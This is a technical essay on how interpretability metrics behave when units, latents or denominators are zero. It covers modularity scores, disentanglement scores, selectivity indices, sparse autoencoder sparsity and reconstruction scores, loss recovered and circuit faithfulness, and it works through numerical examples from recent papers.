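*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early study that two later papers have since replaced, measured modularity in trained networks against a baseline that accounts for sparsity. The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify small images, and during training they pruned 90% of the weights by setting the smallest ones to zero. They then divided each network into four clusters and calculated the n-cut. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times, which preserved the network's sparsity and distribution of weights, and repeated the clustering.

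| Training data (10 networks each, no dropout) | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 60,000 random images with random labels | 2.09 | 2.08 | 0 |

How modular a network looks depends heavily on the baseline. The MNIST networks look much more modular than untrained, unpruned networks, mostly because they are sparser. The untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, while shuffled networks with the same number of weights as the MNIST networks scored 2.04. Sparsity had a similar effect in networks trained on random images, which learned nothing. Their n-cut before pruning was 2.34, about the same as without training, and pruning alone lowered it to 2.09. On CIFAR-10, five of the ten networks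 were less modular than all of their shuffled versions.

The researchers left out neurons that had lost all their weights, because they play no role in the network and make the clustering unstable. This avoids the 0/0 described above but makes the comparison slightly unequal. Shuffling spreads the remaining weights evenly over the layer. A hidden neuron has 512 possible connections to its neighbouring hidden layers, and the chance that all of them are zero after shuffling is about 0.9⁵¹², or less than one in 10²³. The shuffled networks therefore keep almost all their hidden neurons, while the trained network may have lost some. Part of the difference in n-cut could come from the number of neurons rather than how they connect.

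A second baseline in the same study removes this difference by shuffling only the nonzero weights, which keeps every connection in place and changes only its strength. In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks shown, these versions were more modular than fully shuffled ones but less modular than the trained networks, so both the pattern of connections and their strengths contributed to modularity.

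That still doesn't mean the clusters do separate jobs that a person would recognize. With the random dataset reduced to 3,000 images and longer training, networks without dropout memorized all the labels. All ten were more modular than their shuffled versions, with a mean n-cut of 1.88, the same as for clothing. The labels were arbitrary, so the clusters had no natural subtasks to reflect.

### Scores for single units

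The idea of a modular unit comes from research on disentanglement, which aims for representations in which each unit, or latent dimension, corresponds to one factor of the data, such as an object's size or colour. Ridgeway and Mozer proposed a score for this in 2018. It starts from the mutual information between a unit's activation and each of N factors. If m_max is the largest of these values, the score is

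1 − Σ mᵢ² / ((N − 1) × m_max²),

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest value. A unit with values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 1 − 0.02 / (2 × 0.16) = 0.94. A unit with values of 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.0001 also scores 0.94, because only the ratios matter. A dead unit reveals nothing about any factor, so all the values are zero and the formula gives 0/0.

The disentanglement part of another set of scores, known as DCI, behaves similarly. It starts from the importance of a unit for predicting each factor and divides each importance by their sum, which gives shares p₁ to p_N. The score is

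1 − (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log N.

If one factor has all the importance, the entropy in the numerator is 0 and the score is 1. If all factors have equal importance, the entropy is log N and the score is 0. For a unit with no importance, each share is 0/0.

In both formulas, the place where the code deals with the zeros decides between the best and the worst score:

| Treatment of a unit without information | Score |
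|---|---|
| Add epsilon to every value before dividing | 0 |
| Add epsilon only to the divisor | 1 |
| Replace undefined ratios or shares with 0, then finish the calculation | 1 |
| Replace an undefined final score with 0 | 0 |

Adding epsilon to every value makes the unit look as if it responded equally to all factors. Adding it only to the divisor makes all the ratios or shares zero, so nothing is subtracted from 1 and the score is 1.

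Latte, a Python package with metrics for learned representations, implements the Ridgeway–Mozer modularity score with a threshold of 10⁻¹², but its documentation doesn't make clear what score a dead latent gets. According to the documentation, a latent–attribute pair below the threshold has its "modularity contribution zeroed". A dead latent scores 1 if this refers to the term that the formula subtracts, and 0 if it refers to the latent's score. The documentation also describes the threshold as applying to mutual information in one sentence and to variance in the next.

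A weighted average avoids this problem, unlike a plain average over units. The overall DCI score usually weights each unit by its share of the total importance, so a unit with zero importance does not affect the overall score, whatever its own score is. The weighting fails only if every unit has zero importance.

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, reports a plain average for networks with many dead units. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalizes to new data only much later. Leon tested whether seven mechanisms borrowed from biology could shorten this delay in networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. In one task, each input was a list of 40 signs and the label was the product of the first three. For each neuron, Leon calculated the share of its activity that fell in each class. The specialization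 score has the same form as DCI, and a simpler score, purity, is the largest share.

In the configuration that generalized fastest, 83.3% of the neurons were dead. The shares are undefined for these neurons, and the paper doesn't state a fallback value, but it can be inferred from the averages. With two classes, the larger share is always at least 0.5, so a live neuron can't have a purity below that. The mean purity was 0.096, so dead neurons must have counted as 0 or close to it. The mean specialization was 0.024, but it would have been at least 0.833 if dead neurons had counted as 1.

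| Treatment of the dead neurons | Mean specialization |
|---|---|
| Counted as 0, as reported | 0.024 |
| Left out | 0.14 |
| Counted as 1 | 0.86 |

Counting dead neurons as 0 can make comparisons misleading. In a configuration without homeostasis, the mechanism that adjusts how easily each neuron fires, 46.5% of neurons were dead and the mean specialization was 0.070, almost three times the mean in the fastest configuration. Among live neurons, however, the means were 0.13 without homeostasis and 0.14 in the fastest configuration, so the reported difference mostly reflects the number of dead neurons.

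Neuron Hoyer sparsity, in the same table, has the opposite convention. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high if a neuron's activity is concentrated on a few inputs. Its mean in the fastest configuration was 0.855. Only 16.7% of the neurons were alive, so the mean couldn't have been above 0.167 if the dead ones had scored 0. They must have scored about 1. The same dead neurons therefore account for much of both the low specialization and the high sparsity, though a reader who sees the two in neighbouring columns might look for an explanation in the network.

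Leon's second task, sorting points from four noisy clusters, produced no dead neurons either with all seven mechanisms or with none. Mean specialization was 0.105 without the mechanisms and 0.720 with them. The share of activations above the cutoff also fell from 80% to 18%, which matters because neurons that rarely fire can score high by chance. A neuron that fires on a single input has all its activity in one cluster and scores 1. If it fires equally strongly on two random inputs, they come from the same cluster about a quarter of the time, for a score of 1, and otherwise the score is 0.5, so the expected score is 0.62. But this effect shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. A neuron that fires at random on 18% of the 400 inputs would score only about 0.015, so chance can't explain the rise to 0.720 unless a large share of the neurons fired on just a handful of inputs.

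### Selectivity compared with ablation

Many studies use a simpler index to decide whether a unit prefers one task to another. If a and b are a unit's variance in the two tasks, the index is

(a − b) / (a + b).

The score is 1 if the unit varies only in the first task, −1 if it varies only in the second, and 0 if it varies equally in both. It has the same form as the selectivity index of Leavitt and Morcos but uses variances instead of mean activations. A unit with a variance of 10⁻⁹ in the first task and none in the second scores 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁹ = 1, the same as a unit with a variance of 10 in the first task and none in the second. Adding Leavitt and Morcos's constant of 10⁻⁷ to the divisor would lower the first unit's score to about 0.01 and barely change the other's.

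Softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU that computes ln(1 + eˣ), easily produces such small variances because its output gets very close to zero but never reaches it. If a unit's input stays at −10 in one task and switches between −10 and −9 in the other, its output is constant in the first task and switches between about 0.00005 and 0.00012 in the second. The variance is zero in the first task and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ in the second, so the index is 1 or −1 even though the unit is practically silent in both.

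Noise can also produce high values when there are few trials. Researchers often count a unit as specialized if the index is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that one variance is more than three times the other. A unit whose activity is only normally distributed noise, equally strong in both tasks, would pass this test about 12% of the time with ten trials per task and two-thirds of the time with two.

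In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) compared this index with the effect of removing units. They trained recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, on 11 tasks, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus units, 74% of the units were specialized for one of these two tasks, compared with 30% in networks with tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The formula they give has no minimum variance.

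They then ablated the part of the network assigned to each task and measured the loss of accuracy on both tasks. In neuroscience, a double dissociation occurs when damage to one area impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. Saha and colleagues measure this with a double dissociation index (DDI), which is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results set to 0. If the intended losses are 0.5 and 0.4 and the unintended ones are 0.1 and 0.2, the DDI is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

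| What the researchers ablated | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by their selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotating the activations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, 30% of the units passed the test for specialization, but removing them harmed the other task at least as much as the task they appeared to specialize in. A search for a better assignment of whole units raised the DDI only to 0.08. Selectivity was therefore not evidence that the two tasks used separate units. The tasks depended on partly separate directions in activation space, which no single unit represented.

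The DDI handles dead units more safely than the selectivity index does. Setting a dead unit to zero changes nothing, so ablating a group of them harms neither task and gives a DDI of 0, the worst value. The softplus result of 0.59 is therefore good evidence that many of the selective units in those networks contributed to task performance, although it can't rule out that some of the 74% were nearly silent. A DDI of 0.00 is harder to interpret. Because negative results become 0, it can mean that ablation had no effect, harmed both tasks equally, or mostly harmed the wrong one. Saha and colleagues report that unintended damage was the reason in the tanh networks, which can't be determined from the index alone.

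A flexible transformation might create a dissociation that isn't in the network, so the researchers tested for this in ten networks trained on a different pair of tasks. The learned transformation gave a mean DDI of 0.261, while random transformations that stretched the space by the same amounts gave 0.0009 and transformations learned from shuffled targets gave 0.010. The method also gave low scores, as it should, for pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as the same comparison with and without a delay. The highest DDI for these pairs was 0.052.

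For image models, Saha and colleagues used a score closer to the selectivity index. They looked for one set of directions that represents an image's content and another that represents its artistic style. To score the content directions, they measured how accurately each set retrieves images with the same content, subtracted the style directions' accuracy from the content directions' accuracy, and divided the difference by the content directions' accuracy. Each test image had 99 matches among 9,999 others, so random retrieval would be right 1% of the time. If the content directions were right 1% of the time and the style directions never were, the score would be 1 even though the content directions did no better than chance. The equivalent score for style needs the most care in ResNets, a family of image models, because their style retrieval was weak for every type of transformation, which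 makes the divisor small.

### Leaving out quiet units

Several recent studies avoid undefined scores by leaving out units that hardly vary or hardly matter. Leon does this for the mean absolute correlation between neurons, which measures how redundant they are. The value was 0.129 in the configuration with 83.3% dead neurons and 0.118 in the one with 46.5%. These values are similar, but the first covers at most 167 of the 1,000 neurons, and so less than 3% of all pairs, while the second may cover up to 29%. If the undefined correlations had been counted as 0, the averages would have been at most about 0.004 and 0.034.

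Excluding dead neurons is right when measuring redundancy among the neurons a network uses, but dead neurons can also be informative. Leon argues that in the 40-sign task they are evidence that the network has compressed its computation, because about seven neurons were enough to reproduce all of its decisions on the training data. An average over live neurons would hide this unless the paper also reported the share of dead ones, as Leon's does.

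*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) selects neurons by importance instead of variance. For an ordinary neuron, importance is the size of its output weight multiplied by the length of its vector of input weights. The researchers rank all neurons and keep the smallest set that accounts for at least 99.9% of the total importance. They call this rule descriptive and don't guarantee how much of the network's accuracy the set retains. Because the rule doesn't depend on activations, a ReLU neuron with large weights and a strongly negative bias can pass it without ever firing on the data. Such a neuron would contribute nothing to the output but would still have a defined specialization score, because the score measures how the neuron's weights align with certain directions and ignores the bias.

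A variance filter can remove units that the network needs. A tanh unit that stays at 0.9 on every input has no variance, so its selectivity index is 0/0 and most filters would discard the unit. But it adds a constant 0.9 times its output weight to each unit it feeds into, and training has adjusted the rest of the network to that constant. Setting the unit to zero could impair performance on every task. A variance filter can also remove a needed unit that is constant on the test data but varies on inputs that the test data lack.

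A fixed variance threshold can also bias comparisons between networks. If a researcher removes every unit with a variance below 0.001, a network whose activations are ten times smaller has variances a hundred times smaller and loses many more units, even if its output weights are larger and it computes the same function. A threshold relative to the layer's median or total variance avoids this, although the median is useless if more than half of the units are dead.

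Ablation can show whether the variance of the units left after filtering reflects computation that the network's tasks depend on. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, grouped units by the parts of each task in which they varied most. They had penalized high activity during training, which pushes the activity of unused units toward zero. When they set all the units in one group to zero, performance fell on tasks that relied on that group's computation, such as remembering or reversing a direction, but not on others. Ablating the units that a filter has removed would show whether the network can perform its tasks without them.

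## Sparsity and reconstruction scores

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by two scores, one for how few latents are active and one for how closely it rebuilds the original activations. An SAE with no active latents gets the best possible result on the simplest sparsity score. On other sparsity scores, its result depends on how the code avoids dividing by zero.

### Three sparsity scores for an empty vector

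The simplest score, L0, is the number of nonzero entries in a vector, usually averaged over inputs. The other two measure how unevenly a vector's total is spread over its n entries. The Hoyer score is

(√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. It is 0 if all entries are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, ranks the absolute values from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ:

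2 Σ i xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ) − (n + 1) / n.

It is 0 if all entries are equal and 1 − 1/n if a single entry holds the whole total.

| Vector | L0 | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The last vector contains no information, but its L0 is the lowest possible. Its Hoyer score contains the ratio 0/0, so, as with the specialization scores for single units, the result depends on where the code adds epsilon. If the code adds it to ‖x‖₂, the ratio becomes 0 and the score is (2 − 0) / (2 − 1) = 2, which is clipped to a perfect 1. If the code adds it to every entry instead, the four entries are equal and the score is 0, the worst value. The Gini index is also 0 in that case.

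For an all-zero vector, the Gini formula above with epsilon only in the divisor gives 0 − 5/4 = −1.25, which is clipped to 0. The index can also be written as 1 minus a weighted sum of each entry's share of the total. With epsilon in that divisor, every share is 0, so the index is 1. The two versions agree on every vector with a nonzero entry.

A Hoyer score of 2 is obviously wrong, but the error shrinks as the vector gets longer. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, an all-zero vector scores 128/127, or about 1.008, which looks like a rounding error.

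The best value also depends on what the score is used for. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* applies the Gini index to how often each latent fires. A low value is better here because it means the SAE uses its whole dictionary. If no latent ever fires, adding epsilon to every rate makes the Gini index 0, which is the best possible score.

TopK SAEs, which always keep a fixed number of latents, rarely produce empty vectors, but SAEs that penalize activity can produce nearly empty ones. In one synthetic test in *Feature Starvation*, each input combined exactly 16 features, but one penalty method collapsed to an L0 below 2 at most settings.

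Tiny activations cause the opposite problem by inflating L0. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, count a latent as active only above a threshold, typically 10⁻⁵. They also report how many latents it takes to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation on an input. If no latents activate on an input, each latent's share is 0/0 and no number of latents reaches the target, so the result depends on what the code returns when its search fails.

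### Why sparsity needs a second score

If SAE training penalizes activity strongly enough, the loss is lowest when no latents activate. The SAE then outputs the same vector for every input, and its L0 is 0. This failure shows up in the reconstruction score, because a constant output cannot match activations that vary. An autoencoder that copies its input reconstructs perfectly but isn't sparse.

An SAE can also score perfectly on both sparsity and reconstruction without explaining anything. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory rebuild every activation with an L0 of 1 by acting as a lookup table, with one latent for each activation. They call the trade-off between the two scores necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. In their tests of over 200 SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly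 worse on this trade-off but much better at separating unrelated concepts.

### Explained variance

The most direct reconstruction score is explained variance. If x_j is the activation in dimension j and x̂_j its reconstruction, *Feature Starvation* defines it as

1 − Σ Var(x_j − x̂_j) / Σ Var(x_j),

where the sums run over all dimensions. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A constant target makes the denominator zero. This happens, for example, when a researcher scores each position in a text separately and every text starts with the same marker. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at the first position is then always the same. The SAE therefore makes the same error each time, so the variance of the error is also zero. With epsilon added to the denominator, the score is 1 − 0/ε = 1, however large the error is.

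This happens because the formula ignores constant errors. Even on ordinary data, a reconstruction that is too high by 5 in every dimension would score 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses a safer version, which divides the mean squared error by the mean squared distance between the activations and the average activation in the training data. Suppose the constant target is (10, 10), the training average is (2, 2) and the SAE outputs (0, 0). The squared error is 200 and the squared distance is 128, so the explained variance is 1 − 200/128 = −0.56. With epsilon, the formula in *Feature Starvation* would give 1.

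*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) uses a third version, the squared correlation between each dimension and its reconstruction. Errors of scale, like constant errors, don't affect this score, so halving every reconstructed value would leave it unchanged.

### When one dimension holds most of the variance

Explained variance can also be misleading when the target varies a lot but most of the variation is in one place. Large language models often have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few positions in the text. The residual stream is the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Reblitz-Richardson found that dimension 458 alone accounted for 59% of the residual variance in Qwen2.5-7B. The largest share for any single dimension was 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and only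 1.4% in OLMo-3.

An SAE could explain 59% of the variance in Qwen with a single latent, by reconstructing dimension 458 and replacing every other dimension with its mean. The decoder bias would hold the lowest value of dimension 458 and the means of the other dimensions, and the latent would add the amount by which dimension 458 exceeds its lowest value. This SAE would have an L0 of at most 1 but would carry no information about thousands of other dimensions. If an SAE reconstructs dimension 458 exactly and has a total explained variance of 0.80, it explains only (0.80 − 0.59) / 0.41 = 51% of the remaining variance.

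Delisle and Tan measured the effect in trained SAEs. They looked at the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. In the middle layers of ten language models, it held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. These shares aren't comparable with the 59% above, because a principal component can combine several dimensions and the two studies used different samples of activations. If w is the component's share of the variance, then

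unexplained share of total = w × (unexplained share of component) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest).

The SAEs rebuilt the first component almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. In GPT-2, w was 0.97 and the SAEs left about 14% of the rest unexplained. The total left unexplained was about 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.4%, which gave a reported score of 99.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs left 33% of the rest unexplained but the reported score was higher, at 99.96%, so comparing the two scores would favour the SAEs that explained less of the rest.

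The first component matters to the model, so an SAE should reproduce it. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which removing the weights that create massive activations severely damaged language models. But the component is only one direction, so reconstructing it gives little information about the rest of the dictionary. Reconstructing it can also make the dictionary harder to interpret, because different sets of latents can combine to form the same direction. In five of the ten models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Among 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 had no match.

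Leaving out the first position in each text doesn't always solve the problem. It reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Reporting the explained variance outside the first component alongside the total is more reliable. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations without the component and added it back afterwards, which reduced the error outside it by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. The problem is smaller in some published SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the first component was about 2.1 times the total unexplained share, and other collections that normalize activations before training showed a much smaller effect. Massive activations also distort some of the null distributions used to test directions in activation space.

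Averages over tokens can hide failures too. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained a standard SAE on Qwen3-8B whose overall explained variance was 0.77. On the quarter of tokens with the largest activations, explained variance was −184, and the reconstructions were 9.5 times as large as the originals. The 0.77 can't be a simple average of the four quarters, because that would be about −45 even if the other three were perfect, so it must give the failing tokens much less weight or come from a different sample. The −184 comes from one training run, but a separately trained SAE had the same problem.

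### Loss recovered

The same SAE did very well on a test of the model's behaviour. For this test, researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the model's loss, which is low if the model assigns a high probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. Loss recovered compares the result with a floor, the loss after ablating the activations entirely:

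(floor loss − loss with SAE) / (floor loss − clean loss).

The score is 1 if the SAE does no damage and 0 if it is as harmful as the ablation. Naihin and Stambler's SAEs scored between 0.991 and 0.993. One reason the scores are high is that the model rescales its activations before each layer uses them, so a reconstruction that is too large has little effect. The choice of ablation, which sets the floor, also tends to raise scores.

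Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.3. Replacing the activations with their mean raises the loss to 4.0, and replacing them with zeros raises it to 13.0.

| Output in place of the activations | Loss | Score with mean-ablation floor | Score with zero-ablation floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Mean activation | 4.0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Zeros | 13.0 | −9 | 0 |

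The loss rises by 0.3 in both columns, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 26% less probability, since e^(−0.3) = 0.74. With the zero-ablation floor, even an SAE whose features never activate and which always outputs the mean activation would score 0.90. Its L0 would be 0, so it would look excellent on both sparsity and reconstruction.

A loss of 13.0 is also worse than the loss of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 that a model would get by assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens. In this example, zero ablation removes information and also makes the model assign too much probability to wrong tokens.

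Current SAE benchmarks nevertheless use zero ablation as the floor, including SAEBench and the more recent benchmark by Zhang and Wang, which covers more than 600 SAEs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already defined the score so that an SAE that always outputs zeros gets 0%. SAEBench also has a score based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains, this score divides the divergence caused by the SAE by the divergence caused by zero ablation and subtracts the result from 1, so it depends on the same floor.

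Researchers have raised several objections to zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads, zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Feature Starvation* argues that zeros push a model outside its normal range of activations, which exaggerates the effect of the ablation. The paper uses the mean of each batch as its floor and describes this as a harder test, because the mean already contains the most common features.

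Mean ablation also has drawbacks. The mean depends on the text it is calculated from, so two researchers can get different floors for the same model. In *Thinking Sparks!*, the prompts varied so much that a suitable reference was hard to find, and its mean ablations often barely distinguished between groups of heads. A stricter alternative is to use the constant that gives the lowest loss. If that loss were 3.8 in the example above, the SAE would score (3.8 − 3.3) / (3.8 − 3.0) = 0.63.

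For SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, the choice of floor changes the size of the differences in score but not the ranking, because the score falls linearly as the loss rises. A second SAE with a loss of 3.6 would score 0.94 against the first SAE's 0.97 with the zero-ablation floor, and 0.40 against 0.70 with the mean-ablation floor. This matters for comparisons with baselines, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found only modest drops in these scores for SAEs with frozen random parts. Comparisons between layers or models are less reliable, because each has its own floor. Reporting the rise in loss, 0.3 for the first SAE, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a floor.

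The score is undefined if ablating the layer has no effect on the loss. Suppose the clean loss, the loss with the SAE and the floor are all 3.0. With epsilon added to the divisor, the formula above gives 0. The 2024 paper on gated SAEs uses an equivalent formula, 1 minus the share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover, but with the same epsilon it gives 1.

### Dead latents

None of these reconstruction scores measures how much of the dictionary the SAE uses. To find out, researchers count the latents that never, or hardly ever, fire in a sample. The count depends on the sample size. A latent that fires once per million tokens has a 99.6% chance of looking dead in a batch of 4,096 tokens, a 37% chance in a million tokens and almost no chance in ten million. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that some latents that appeared dead did fire, but too rarely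 to show up in the counting window.

Variational autoencoders have a clearer boundary between active and inactive dimensions than SAEs do. A common rule counts a dimension as active if the variance of its average code is above 0.01. Clapham and colleagues compared this rule with one based on entropy in 180 models, and the two disagreed on less than 1% of dimensions because the active and collapsed groups were far apart. SAE latents can fire at any rate from never to constantly, so the choice of cutoff matters more for them.

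Reported rates of dead latents range from 0% to more than 90%:

| SAE | Dead latents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million latents, trained by Anthropic | about 65% | Zhang and Wang, citing earlier work |
| 16 million latents, trained by OpenAI on GPT-4 | 7% | Zhang and Wang, citing earlier work |
| TopK on Llama 3.1 8B, no method to revive latents | 80% to 88% | *Feature Starvation* |
| TopK on Pythia 70M, no method to revive latents | 2% to 14% | *Feature Starvation* |
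| Main SAEs on Qwen3-8B | 0% | Naihin and Stambler |
| Variant without normalized encoder weights | 93% | Naihin and Stambler |

These figures are based on different models, samples and definitions, so small differences between them mean little. The methods used to revive latents during training probably account for part of the range.

An SAE can reconstruct well even when most of its latents are dead. *Feature Starvation* compares SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B with about 128 active latents per input. The TopK SAE had 80.3% dead latents and an explained variance of 0.66, while the paper's own method had 39.3% dead latents and an explained variance of only 0.47. A researcher who looked only at L0 and explained variance would choose the TopK SAE without learning that it used about 26,000 of its 131,072 latents.

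Researchers have a good reason to leave dead latents out of scores for individual latents. Nobody can say what concept a latent represents if it never fires, and any score for it would be a fallback value. Zhang and Wang test explanations only for latents that fire in at least 80 text sequences, because they need 20 to write each explanation and 60 to test it. But an average over the remaining latents can make a poor dictionary look good, as in this made-up comparison:

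| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Live latents | 500 | 9,000 |
| Interpretable share of live latents | 90% | 70% |
| Interpretable share of all latents | 4.5% | 63% |
| Number of interpretable latents | 450 | 6,300 |

If a paper reports only the third row, A looks better, although B has 14 times as many interpretable latents. Something similar could happen with the image generator in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. Without normalization, its SAEs reconstructed activations adequately and their live latents seemed interpretable, but fewer than 1,000 latents were alive.

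Counting dead latents as uninterpretable only partly solves the problem. Deleting the 9,500 dead latents from A would raise the interpretable share of all latents from 4.5% to 90%, even though its reconstructions would be the same and it would still have 450 interpretable latents.

Leaving out dead latents can also worsen a score. Zhang and Wang measure redundancy by looking for pairs of latents with nearly the same decoder direction, and they exclude pairs with a latent that never fires. In dictionary A, the 500 live latents form 124,750 pairs, out of 50 million pairs in total. If 1% of the live pairs are redundant and no pair with a dead latent is, including the dead latents would lower the redundancy rate from 1% to 0.0025% and make the dictionary look almost free of duplicates.

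Excluding dead latents is harmless if the paper also reports the size of the dictionary, the number of live latents and the number of latents scored. The number scored can be much smaller than the number live, because requiring a latent to activate on a minimum number of sequences, such as 80, also removes live latents that rarely activate. The paper should also state how many tokens it used to decide which latents were dead, since some of them could activate in a larger sample and would then count toward the average.

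## Faithfulness scores

Faithfulness scores for circuits usually have the same form as loss recovered, with the floor at 0 and the full model at 1. For circuits, however, the floor can be so close to the full model that a small difference between the circuit and the model produces almost any score.

### Clean and corrupted inputs

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a language model should continue the sentence "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Researchers measure performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom". The sentence above is the clean input. A corrupted input has the same structure, but nothing in it favors "Anna" over "Tom". For example, a third name can replace the second "Tom".

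To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the clean input but fix every connection outside the circuit at the activation it has on the corrupted input. Normalized faithfulness is then

F = (circuit − floor) / (model − floor),

where "circuit" is the performance in this test, "model" is the full model's performance on the clean input, and "floor" is its performance on the corrupted input. If the three logit differences are 3, 4 and 1, F is 2/3 = 0.67. An empty circuit scores 0, because all its connections carry corrupted activations, and a circuit that contains the whole model scores 1.

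An earlier score for the same task does not subtract a floor. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe it as the logit difference recovered, which is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's. In the example, the circuit would get 75%, but an empty circuit would get 25%. Subtracting the floor corrects this but makes the denominator smaller. The new denominator is the amount by which the corruption lowers the model's logit difference, and it can be tiny, zero or negative.

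### Scores above 1

*Query Circuits* gives three examples of what can happen. The researchers looked for circuits that explain a language model's answer to one multiple-choice question about marketing. They measured performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The corrupted input kept the options but replaced the question with a general request to pick the most likely answer.

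| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, clean input | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Model, corrupted input (floor) | −0.16 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Circuit | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Denominator (model − floor) | 0.12 | −0.22 | 0.43 |
| Normalized faithfulness, F | 2.15 | 1.32 | −1.57 |
| F clipped to the range from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bounded score from the paper | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

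The first three rows contain rounded values, so recalculating F from them gives slightly different results.

On question 1, the model gave the correct option less probability than the average wrong one, while the circuit gave it more. Clipping would turn this disagreement into a perfect score. The small denominator also makes F sensitive to noise. A change of 0.01 in the circuit's performance changes F by about 0.08 on question 1 but only 0.02 on question 3.

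On question 2, the denominator is negative because the model did better without the question than with it. The circuit did worse than the model, so the numerator is even more negative and F is above 1. A worse circuit would score even higher. If its performance were −0.05 instead of 0.09, F would be −0.44 / −0.22 = 2.

The bounded score is the capped ratio described earlier, subtracted from 1. The paper calls it Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), and it can also be written in terms of F:

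NDF = 1 − min(|1 − F|, 1) = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − floor|, 1).

The NDF is 0.68 on question 2, because 1.32 misses the ideal by 0.32, and 0 on question 1, because 2.15 misses it by more than 1. Overshooting no longer raises a circuit's score, and a small denominator now tends to lower the score instead of raising it. Understating faithfulness is safer than overstating it, but it is still an error. Questions 1 and 3 both get an NDF of 0, although the circuit missed the model's performance by 0.14 on question 1 and by 1.09 on question 3.

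NDF and F share a denominator, so both are 0/0 if the corruption changes no activations. With epsilon in the denominator, F is 0, the score of an empty circuit, while the second form of the NDF formula gives every circuit a perfect score of 1.

The denominator is also zero if corruption changes the activations but happens to leave performance the same. An empty circuit still matches the model's performance because it reproduces the corrupted run, but a larger circuit mixes clean and corrupted activations and may perform differently. With epsilon in the second form, the empty circuit would then get an NDF of 1 and the larger one an NDF close to 0.

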